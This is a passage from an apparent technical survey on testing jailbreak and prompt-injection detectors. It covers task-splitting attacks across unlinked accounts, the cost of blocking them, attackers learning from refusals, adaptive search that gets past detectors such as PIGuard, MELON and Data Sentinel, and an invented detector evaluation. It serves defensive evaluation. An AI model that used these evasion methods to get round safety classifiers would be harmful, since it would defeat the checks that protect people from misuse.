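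The team trained and tested TwinGate on 3.62 million requests, including pieces of over 8,600 harmful tasks. They used the same language models to split harmful and harmless tasks, so that TwinGate couldn't identify the harmful ones by writing style. On tasks absent from the training data, TwinGate detected over 76% of the harmful ones, with a false-positive rate below 0.2%. Simulated adaptive attacks succeeded 18% of the time.

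These are strong results for a detector that ignores accounts, but the harmful and harmless tasks probably differed in subject. The harmful tasks came from collections of forbidden requests, while the harmless ones came from general instruction collections, after the team discarded any that a safety classifier flagged. The later paper examines a much harder case, in which a customer needs piece A for honest work.

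### Who combines the answers

Sun and colleagues distinguish two ways of grouping requests. A linkable group contains the requests that the service can connect, for example through an account, a payment card or their timing. An access coalition contains the requests whose answers one party can combine. A company's account may be one linkable group but contain many access coalitions if its employees never share answers. An attacker's requests from three unconnected accounts form three linkable groups but one access coalition.

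The service needs to identify the coalitions but can observe only the linkable groups. Suppose three new accounts ask for A, B and C. They could belong to three strangers or to one attacker. If the requests, times and account details are the same in both cases, no detector can tell them apart, even though only the second case is an attack.

Reading the model's answers or internal activations doesn't solve this problem. The service computes both from the same requests, so they are the same in the two worlds. They can help a detector recognise that a request provides piece A, but they contain no information about who will combine A with B.

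Clustering can still work in practice because real attackers often leave traces. In the clustering study, the pieces of a task shared subtle features that came from the attacker's goal, and the background traffic wasn't designed to include honest requests for the same pieces. Sun and colleagues ask how well any defence could do if attackers left no such traces.

### The price of stopping one attempt

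A matched benign request is an honest customer's request for a piece of a task that an attacker also needs. Suppose an attacker splits a task into pieces A, B and C and sends one request for each. During the attack, honest customers send 4 matched requests for A, 10 for B and 20 for C.

If nothing distinguishes the attacker's request for A from the other four, a defender who refuses it with probability p must also refuse each of the others with probability p. On average, the defender then refuses 4p requests from honest customers. Refusing any one piece stops the task, and refusing B or C would turn away more honest customers than refusing A, so full protection requires at least d = 4 refusals of honest customers.

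A defender who must protect many tasks pays for the cheapest piece of each. Let D be the sum of these costs over all tasks, and let B now stand for the expected number of matched benign requests that the defender is willing to refuse during an attack. The lowest possible attack success rate, for the task the defender protects least well, is

attack success = max(0, 1 − B/D).

The defender can reach this limit by making one hidden random choice per attack. With probability B/D, it refuses every request for the cheapest piece of each task. Otherwise, it refuses nothing.

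The result assumes that the attacker tries each piece once, with a plan fixed in advance, and can't complete the task any other way. It also assumes that each matched request belongs to only one piece of one task. The most important assumption is that nothing visible to the service shows which request for a piece is the attacker's. Other assumptions favor the defender, which can use unlimited computation and knows exactly which piece every request provides.

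The paper's balanced case has 91 tasks split into 365 pieces, with one matched benign request for each piece. Stopping a task requires refusing at least one benign request, so D = 91. To stop every task, the operator must therefore refuse 91 of the 365 benign requests, or 24.9%. If the operator will refuse at most 1% of them, B is 3.65 and attack success is 1 − 3.65/91, or 96%.

Sun and colleagues also collected 11,393 matched benign requests for the same pieces. Some pieces were less popular than others, so a defender can block fewer benign requests by refusing those. With this strategy, full protection blocks 17.5% of the matched requests. If the defender can block at most 1% of them, attacks still succeed about 94% of the time.

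### Trying again

A refused attacker can reword the request or send it from another account. If each try at a piece succeeds independently with probability r, the chance of getting the piece within R tries is

1 − (1 − r)^R.

The attacker needs every piece, so the chance of completing the task is the product of the chances of getting each piece. With four pieces, r = 0.8 and one try per piece, that is 0.8⁴, or 41%. With two tries per piece, the chance of getting each piece rises to 96%, and the chance of completing the task rises to 85%. With three tries per piece, the chance of completing the task is 97%.

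A defender can prevent this by always refusing one necessary piece, so that r is zero however often the attacker asks. But if the attacker's requests look like everyone else's, honest customers can never get that piece either. Refusing 99% of the time isn't enough, because an attacker who makes up to 100 independent tries would still get the piece 63% of the time.

Attackers also learn from visible refusals which kinds of request get through, as they do with image detectors. The defender learns less, because they can't tell whether a refusal stopped an attacker or an honest customer.

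Sun and colleagues tested this kind of learning in 3,072 simulated settings. The attacker could vary the wording, the use of accounts and the amount of harmless traffic, but saw only whether the service allowed or blocked each request. An attacker using a standard learning method, which increasingly favours whatever has worked so far, reached a median success rate of 99.4% with one try per piece. An attacker with a fixed approach reached 47.2%. These settings assume the defence stays the same while the attacker learns, so an operator might slow the attacker down by changing the rules often.

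### Ten policies on the same traffic

To test defences, Sun and colleagues generated programming tasks related to cyberattacks. They kept a task only if two commercial models refused it, the attacker's own model couldn't do it alone, and the combined answers to its pieces passed automatic tests. Of 491 tasks, 262 qualified, and 91 of these had enough matched benign requests for every piece. The success rates below therefore apply to tasks known to work when split. Splitting failed for nearly half of the original 491 tasks, even without a defence.

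The researchers compared ten policies, including one with no defence and one that used information no real operator has. They chose each threshold on separate data, aiming to refuse at most 1% of matched benign requests and 0.5% of unrelated traffic. The table shows the results for one try per piece on the main test tasks.

| Policy | Attack success | Matched benign requests refused |
|---|---|---|
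| No defence | 100% | 0% |
| Word-based classifier of the current request | 94.6% | 1.32% |
| Granite Guardian, a safety classifier | 100% | 0% |
| TwinGate, adapted | 100% | 0% |
| Clustering monitor, adapted | 100% | 0% |
| Judge with a running summary of related requests | 97.6% | 0.64% |
| Judge with descriptions of the protected tasks | 94.4% | 1.38% |
| Judge with a record of capabilities requested | 100% | 0% |
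| Matching of requests to known pieces | 93.9% | 1.42% |
| Exact knowledge of every piece, with one record for all users | 0% | 22.3% |

Only the judge with the running summary reduced attack success while staying within both caps, and the reduction was just 2.4 percentage points. The last policy stopped every attack but refused more than a fifth of the matched requests. When it instead kept a separate record for each linkable group, attackers who used new accounts succeeded every time.

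On task families new to the defences, with the largest number of matched benign requests, every policy within the caps let at least 99% of attacks succeed on the first try and all of them by the second. The defences did better when few honest customers requested the same pieces. In the setting with the fewest such customers, the running-summary judge limited attack success to 40% with one try and 84% with five.

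The table is weaker evidence about particular designs than it looks. Every matched benign request began with the same template, and the four language-model judges, including the adapted clustering monitor, read only the first 400 characters, so they almost never reached the actual question in a benign request. The judges also used a much smaller model than a large company would. TwinGate read only the first 64 tokens of requests that were typically more than 1,300 tokens long.

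When Sun and colleagues removed the template and rescored the requests, the scores barely distinguished the original attack requests from the matched benign ones, which fits the theory. Repairing TwinGate's input improved its recognition of the pieces but still produced no usable threshold. These results don't show how often real attackers' requests look exactly like real customers' requests, because the test is built on the assumption that they do, and language models wrote the matched requests.

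The rate of wrongful refusals also depends on which benign requests are counted. In one traffic mixture, only 0.061% of benign requests asked for any protected piece, so refusing a quarter of those would affect about 0.016% of all benign requests. Sun and colleagues warn that counting all benign requests can make a burdensome defence look harmless. The refusals would also fall entirely on the few customers who need those pieces. An operator might still reasonably accept this to prevent a catastrophe, if it could list the dangerous tasks and recognise their pieces.

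### When honest customers are recognisable

The one-attempt limit no longer applies if the service can recognize honest customers by their history. For example, if the same long-standing groups of customers regularly request a piece of the task and the attacker uses a new account, the service can refuse the first request from any unfamiliar group and allow later ones.

In the most favourable arrangement that Sun and colleagues tested, this rule stopped every one-try attack by refusing 91 of the 11,393 matched requests, or 0.8%. When every honest customer also appeared as a newcomer, stopping every attack required refusing 17.5%. In random arrangements between these extremes, with refusals capped at 1%, the attack success rate ranged from about 36% to 91%, with a median of 80%.

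Retries weaken this defence too. If attackers will try twice, the service has to refuse newcomers twice, which means refusing about 1.6% of matched requests even in the best arrangement. If refusals are capped at 1%, the service can apply the rule to only 63% of attacks, so 37% succeed. With sixteen tries, 92% succeed.

That increase depends on how the operator counts the harm. Refusing an honest newcomer sixteen times adds sixteen refused requests but only one disappointed customer. If the operator limits the share of customers who never get an answer, instead of counting refused requests, Sun and colleagues' second formula gives the same trade-off for any number of tries. An operator should probably track both measures, since repeated refusals also drive customers away.

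### Identity, account costs and authorization

The remaining options add information about who is asking, or limit what people can do with the answers. Sun and colleagues suggest several such measures but don't test them. The table gives the likely burden on honest customers, which neither they nor Brown and colleagues measured.

| Measure | How it helps | Price in access and privacy |
|---|---|---|
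| Verified identity | Links one person's accounts | Excludes people without accepted documents, and connects names to private prompts |
| A fee or deposit for new accounts | Makes each fresh start cost money | Hits students and people in poorer countries hardest, and payments can reveal identity |
| More trust for older accounts | Makes regular customers recognisable | Newcomers get more refusals, and the operator must keep histories for longer |
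| Authorization for sensitive pieces | Limits a piece to people with an accepted reason | Delays independent researchers, and applicants must disclose their work |
| Running generated code only inside the service | Makes it harder to combine pieces elsewhere | Customers can't freely use the code, and the operator can observe what they run |

A small fee per account would do little by itself to deter attackers. In the test with the most matched requests, attackers who could try each piece up to five times used an average of only 3.5 to 5.4 new accounts per task, so a $10 fee would add at most about $54 per task on average. Identity checks make accounts more expensive to obtain, and Brown and colleagues suggest that providers could adopt banks' "know your customer" rules. Privacy-preserving credentials might let users prove that they hold only one account without giving their names, although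 this would make abuse harder to investigate.

Under the one-attempt limit, an operator needs to put such a check on only one necessary piece of each task, preferably the one that the fewest honest customers want. The operator can ask those customers for authorization instead of refusing them. One check can also cover several tasks if they share the piece it guards. When Sun and colleagues modelled 80% of the pieces as shared between tasks, the proportion of matched requests that a defender had to block for full protection fell from 17.5% to 13.4%.

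Even perfect identity checks can only link accounts to people, so they can't show that different people are working together. Three people with genuine documents can each ask for one piece and combine the answers later. For tasks dangerous enough to attract such a group, authorization is the stronger measure, because any member would need an accepted reason to ask for the guarded piece.

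## Testing a detector against an attacker who knows it

In 2017, almost nobody who proposed a defence against adversarial examples tested it with adaptive attacks, which are designed to beat a particular defence, but by 2020 nearly everyone did. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) substantially weakened all thirteen recent defences they examined, although almost all the inventors had tried adaptive attacks. An adaptive attack can be badly designed, so a tester has to check the attack as well as the detector.

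### Before the first attack

The tester first sets the threshold τ on benign data and then keeps it fixed. A detector might catch 95% of attacks with τ at 0.4 and keep false positives down to 0.1% with τ at 0.7, but an operator can't get both results with a single threshold. If the detector has a second threshold for closing accounts, the tester should fix that in advance too.

The next step is to write down what the attacker knows, what they can see and what resources they may use. This includes their access to the detector as well as their white-box or black-box access to the model. An attacker may have a copy of the detector, see its score, or see only that the service refused a query.

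In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) give their attackers plenty of computing power, because they don't consider a defence secure if a day on a cluster of graphics processors can break it. This is the right way to test whether anyone can beat the detector at all. An operator also wants to know how much computing power an attack needs, since many attackers won't use that much, so the tester should report the attackers' success rate at several levels of computing power.

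The tester should start by running known attacks unchanged. Some detectors fail at this stage, as many did in Carlini and Wagner's study. The tester should also run the same attacks with the detector switched off, to see how much the model resists by itself. In Nasr and colleagues' tests, GPT-5 Mini resisted every fixed prompt injection without a detector, so a 0% attack success rate after adding one would not be evidence that the detector works.

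### Attacking the model and the detector together

The tester then looks for an input x′ that beats both:

maximise L(x′), subject to s(x′) < τ and x′ ∈ A.

Here L measures how close the model is to doing what the attacker wants, s is the detector's score, and A is the set of inputs the attacker may send, such as all images within a distance ε of a photograph. Many search methods need a single number to improve, so testers often use

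J(x′) = L(x′) − λ · max(0, s(x′) − τ).

The penalty is zero once the score is below τ, because lowering the score further gains the attacker nothing. If λ is too small, the penalty has little effect on the search, and if it is too large, the search finds inputs that pass the detector but do no harm. The tester should therefore try several values of λ, or work on one goal at a time as Bryniarski and colleagues did.

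The objective should be consistent, meaning that a higher value always indicates a stronger attack. Tramèr and colleagues found an inconsistent objective in the test of an image detector that has a separate checking network for each label. If the classifier labels an image "cat", the image only has to pass the cat network's check. The inventors' attack raised the highest score among the networks for all wrong labels, so it could raise the dog network's score, which doesn't help when the classifier's label is "cat". Tramèr and colleagues instead chose one wrong label at a time, made the classifier give that label, and then raised only the matching network's score.

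A detector's robust accuracy is the share of images that the system still handles correctly under attack, either by giving the right label or by raising a flag. At a 5% false-positive rate, robust accuracy fell from 30% to 11% for one version of the detector and from 55% to 37% for another.

Sometimes an attacker's simplest method is to imitate a normal input. Another detector in the study adds random noise to an image and checks how much the classifier's scores for the labels change. Its inventors reported that it detected 71.4% of attacks. It worked because standard attacks produce images that are either very near a boundary between labels, where noise changes the label, or classified with unusual confidence. Tramèr and colleagues searched for altered images whose scores matched those of an ordinary image from another class. The detector caught 17% of these, and none after the search also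 accounted for the noise.

### Is the attack itself working?

A low success rate can mean that the detector is strong or that the attack is broken. One way to tell is to let the attacker make unrealistically large changes. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the attacker may change each by 0.5, the attacker can turn every image the same uniform grey, and no classifier can then do better than guessing. In the original test of one of the thirteen defences, attacks that could make changes this large still didn't reduce accuracy on digits to zero, which showed that the attacks were broken.

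The tester should also vary how much effort the attack uses. For the detector with a checking network per label, Tramèr and colleagues doubled the number of search steps to 200 and tried ten starting points. Accuracy fell by only another percentage point, which suggests that the original search had already found most of the successful attacks it could. In another case, they noticed that two versions of an attack succeeded 8.5% and 32% of the time, although such versions usually differ by only a few points. The cause was a missing step in the inventors' code.

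When the target is a language model, someone also has to read its answers to confirm that an attack worked. Nasr and colleagues trained an attacking model by rewarding it when the target became more likely to produce a certain phrase. The attacking model learned to repeat the phrase many times, which raised the reward without testing the defence. Automatic judges of harmful answers have similar faults, so the researchers verified every successful attack by hand.

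### Keeping a stateful detector running

When testing a stateful detector, the tester must run it throughout the attacker's search, with realistic traffic in its query store and the same resets as in deployment. If the tester searches against the unprotected model and sends the detector only the finished input, the test leaves out the queries the detector is meant to catch. Stopping at the first alarm is just as misleading, because a real attacker can learn from refusals, which is how OARS defeated Blacklight.

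The tester should count every query, alarm and account, including those that failed attacks used up. If 100 attacks cost $50 each and 20 succeed, a success costs $250. In general,

cost per success = (c_q·Q + c_a·A + C) / N,

where Q and A are the total numbers of queries and accounts, c_q and c_a are their prices, C is the cost of the attacker's own computing, and N is the number of successes. It is also worth sending each successful input again from a new account, since finding an attack may be expensive while reusing it is nearly free.

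### Signs of a weak test

Most of these signs come from Tramèr and colleagues' case studies. Each is a reason to distrust a good result, though none proves that a detector is weak.

| Sign | Why it is suspicious |
|---|---|
| The "adaptive" attack comes from another paper | It targets a different defence's weakness |
| Success stays low as steps or permitted changes increase | The search is probably stuck |
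| The inventors trained and tested the detector on the same attacks | It may recognise only those attacks |
| All the attacks were made on a different model | Even the best attacks of this kind typically succeed less than half the time |
| Random changes work better than calculated ones | The calculation is misleading the search |
| The attack adds up many goals | One goal may dominate and leave the others unmet |
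| The inventors report little besides a detection rate | Readers can't diagnose a failed attack |

The random changes in the fifth row come from a real case. Standard attacks had done poorly against one defence, but a few thousand random attempts per image brought its accuracy on digits below 50%. The defence was so random that it sometimes mislabelled an unaltered image, so an attacker could submit the same image until the defence mislabelled it.

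### Twelve defences for language models

Nasr and colleagues tested twelve defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Some add protective instructions to the prompt, and others retrain the model on known attacks. Six are detectors. Four of these are classifiers that read text, and the other two give the model a hidden test. For each defence, the researchers chose from four kinds of attack: gradient-based search, an attacking model trained by reinforcement learning, search using a language model that rewrites earlier attempts, and attacks written by people.

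The table shows results for five of the detectors protecting an agent based on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The search attack could use up to 800 queries on each of 80 AgentDojo cases. When the detector was a classifier, the attack had access to both its score and its verdict. The median number of queries includes only successful attacks.

| Detector | Success of fixed attack | Success of adaptive search | Median queries | Ordinary tasks completed |
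|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 20 | 58% |

PIGuard looked perfect against the fixed attack but let 71% of adaptive attacks through. It still did better than the other detectors, but the agent completed only about half as many ordinary tasks with it as without it. Nasr and colleagues didn't set the detectors to a common false-positive rate, so we can't tell whether PIGuard recognises attacks better or just flags more inputs of every kind. They suspect that the little robustness they found might vanish at an acceptable false-positive rate. Many successful injections looked like routine office instructions, which a classifier can hardly flag without also flagging legitimate instructions.

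MELON runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a neutral one. It raises an alarm if the agent takes the same action in both runs, since the command must then have come from the data. Keeping the detector secret helped, but most attacks succeeded anyway. On Llama 3.3 70B, the attack search succeeded 76% of the time without information about MELON and 95% of the time when given its design.

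Data Sentinel, the sixth detector, asks a model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the data, and flags the data if the model fails. The reinforcement learning attack got past it in every case and made the protected model do the attacker's task about as accurately as an undefended one. All the attack's early attempts failed, but midway through training a few partly succeeded and it then improved quickly, so a tester with a smaller budget would probably have called Data Sentinel robust.

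More than 500 people also attacked some of these defences in a competition with $20,000 in prizes. At least one person succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both the participants and the automated search attempted, while the search succeeded in 69% of them. The success rate per submission is much less informative, because the competition rewarded shorter versions of working prompts, which gave participants who had found one a reason to keep submitting variants. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the rate was 9.3% without PromptGuard and 23.8% with it, though PromptGuard presumably didn't help the attackers.

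Defenders may do better than the study's results suggest. Its attackers usually saw more than a customer would, and none of the twelve defences keeps a history of queries, so none could count failed attempts. The study also left out defences that make an agent commit to a plan before it reads untrusted data, because injections can't succeed against them in most of the chosen scenarios.

Evidence from 2026 is mixed. The adaptive attack on HiddenDetect fits the pattern Nasr and colleagues found, but attackers had very little success against Anthropic's final cascade. The cascade guards a narrow set of subjects, so this result doesn't contradict theirs, but it does suggest that a detector can make some attacks much harder.

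### Checking a claim against a theorem

Even a good tester may miss the best attack, so it helps to know which results are implausibly good. Tramèr (2021) provides a check for images in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*. He proves that anyone with a detector robust to changes of size e can build a classifier that is robust to changes of size e/2 and never rejects an image.

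Suppose the detector labels a clean image x correctly, and either rejects or correctly labels every image within a distance e of x. The new classifier receives an altered image z, at most e/2 from x:

1. It runs the detector on z. If the detector accepts z, the classifier returns its label.
2. If the detector rejects z, the classifier searches all images within e/2 of z for one that the detector accepts, and returns that image's label.

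The search always succeeds, because x itself is within range. Any input it finds is at most e/2 + e/2 = e from x, so the detector's label for it is correct. Error-correcting codes work on the same principle, since a code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

This classifier is far too slow to run because it searches an astronomical number of images. Tramèr admits that nobody has ruled out that slow classifiers may be easier to make robust, but he knows of no way to exploit slowness like this. A shortage of training data seems to be the bigger obstacle, and his construction needs no extra data. A detector that implies a record-breaking classifier therefore deserves as much scepticism as a direct claim of such a record.

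To apply the check, let F be the false-positive rate, M the share of attacks the detector misses, and E the classifier's ordinary error rate. Then

robust accuracy ≥ 1 − (F + M + E).

One published detector for CIFAR-10 had F = 20%, M = 19% and E = 5% for changes of up to 4 in ordinary distance, so its robust accuracy should be at least 56%. That implies that a slow classifier exists with 56% robust accuracy at a distance of 2. The best classifier Tramèr knew of had 10% robust accuracy.

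He applied the check to fourteen detectors, and twelve of them implied a classifier better than any available. The table shows four of the fourteen. Distances written as fractions are limits on how much each colour value can change.

| Detector | Robust accuracy implied by its results | At distance | Best classifier at half that distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miller and colleagues' detector | 75% | 2.9 | 30% |
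| Mahalanobis distance (CIFAR-10) | 81% | 20/255 | 59% |
| Feature squeezing (ImageNet) | 67% | 1.0 | 54% |
| Change in scores under noise (CIFAR-10) | 66% | 8/255 | 79% |

Most of the inventors had tested their detectors only against fixed attacks, but Tramèr treated their results as claims about all attacks. The inventors could fairly reply that they made no such claim. In that case, an operator shouldn't expect the same detection rates against an adaptive attacker.

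The last detector passes the check, even though Tramèr and colleagues had already reduced its detection rate to 0%. The check can therefore expose an implausible claim but can't confirm a plausible one. The classifiers in the table were the best in 2021, so a tester today should use current ones.

The theorem also works in reverse. Given a classifier robust at e/2, one can build a slow detector robust at e by rejecting any image within e/2 of one that the classifier labels differently. Results with mathematical guarantees fit this well. One classifier had a guaranteed robust accuracy of 39% at 4/255, and a detector had 37% at 8/255. Letting a system reject images seems to double the change it can withstand, which is a useful but modest improvement.

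### When a service can repair an answer but not detect the attack

A service might also try to give a good answer despite an attack, without necessarily recognising the attack. *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning* (Gluch and Goldwasser, 2025) calls this mitigation. A detection scheme must flag the input whenever the original model's answer is wrong, whereas a mitigation scheme may compute a new answer and must flag the input only if the new answer is wrong.

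For classification, repairing labels and detecting attacks are equally achievable. A service that can repair labels can also detect attacks by comparing the repaired label with the original and raising a flag when they differ. This comparison fails for generated text, because two good summaries of an article will differ even without an attack.

Gluch and Goldwasser prove, under standard kinds of cryptographic assumptions, that there is a task for which mitigation is possible but detection is not. The task has inputs at increasing levels of difficulty, and a correct answer to one input is itself a harder input. An attacker who feeds the model's answers back to it soon reaches a level the model can't handle. Encryption can hide an input's level from a detector, but a mitigation scheme can still answer the input by using a little fresh training data.

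The proof implies that an operator whose detector fails may still be able to protect the answers. It uses an artificial task, so it doesn't show that real jailbreaks are undetectable.

Neither result covers detection from a query history. Both assume that the attacker has the model itself and that the detector judges one input or one batch. Tramèr's construction also needs a fixed verdict for each image, but a stateful detector may accept an image today and refuse it tomorrow. His theorem requires a true measure of distance, which excludes stickers and other patches. Two small patches in opposite corners don't add up to one small patch, so the step from e/2 + e/2 to e fails. The theorem doesn't cover jailbreaks either, because a harmful request needn't be a slightly altered version of a harmless one.

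### An evaluation report for an invented detector

Lantern is an imaginary stateful detector for jailbreaks. It refuses any prompt that scores τ or higher and closes an account after five refusals in 30 days. A useful report on it might begin with these facts:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Benign test data | 3 million queries from 20,000 honest accounts over 30 days, none of them used to set τ |
| False positives | 330 queries refused (0.011%) and 6 accounts closed (0.03%) |
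| What the attacker knows | Lantern's design, and a copy trained on different data |
| What the attacker sees | Answers and refusals, but no scores |
| Budget per forbidden task | 1,000 queries at $0.02 and 60 accounts at $10 |
| Definition of success | Two reviewers agree that the answer gives the forbidden help |

The tester then tries 100 forbidden tasks. The last three columns are averages over successful attacks.

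| Test | Successes | Queries | Alarms | Accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known attacks, Lantern off | 64 of 100 | 35 | 0 | 1 |
| Known attacks, Lantern on | 3 of 100 | 60 | 4 | 1 |
| Adaptive attack, Lantern off | 96 of 100 | 40 | 0 | 1 |
| Adaptive attack, Lantern on | 55 of 100 | 450 | 118 | 24 |
| Successful prompts sent again from new accounts | 51 of 55 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The third row confirms that the adaptive attack works when there is no defense. In the fourth row, every successful attack set off alarms, so Lantern's per-attack detection rate is 100%, even though more than half the attacks succeeded. With 100 tasks, the true success rate could be from about 45% to 65%. It would probably rise with a larger query budget, because only 31 attacks had succeeded after 500 queries.

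A successful attack cost 24 × $10 + 450 × $0.02 = $249 on average, and each of the 45 failures used its full budget of $620. Ignoring the attacker's own computing, the cost per success, including the failures, was about $756, compared with about $12 when Lantern was off. The company can fairly say that Lantern makes finding a new jailbreak roughly 60 times as expensive at the stated false-positive rates, but not that it stops people who copy one, because 93% of the successful prompts worked again on the first try.
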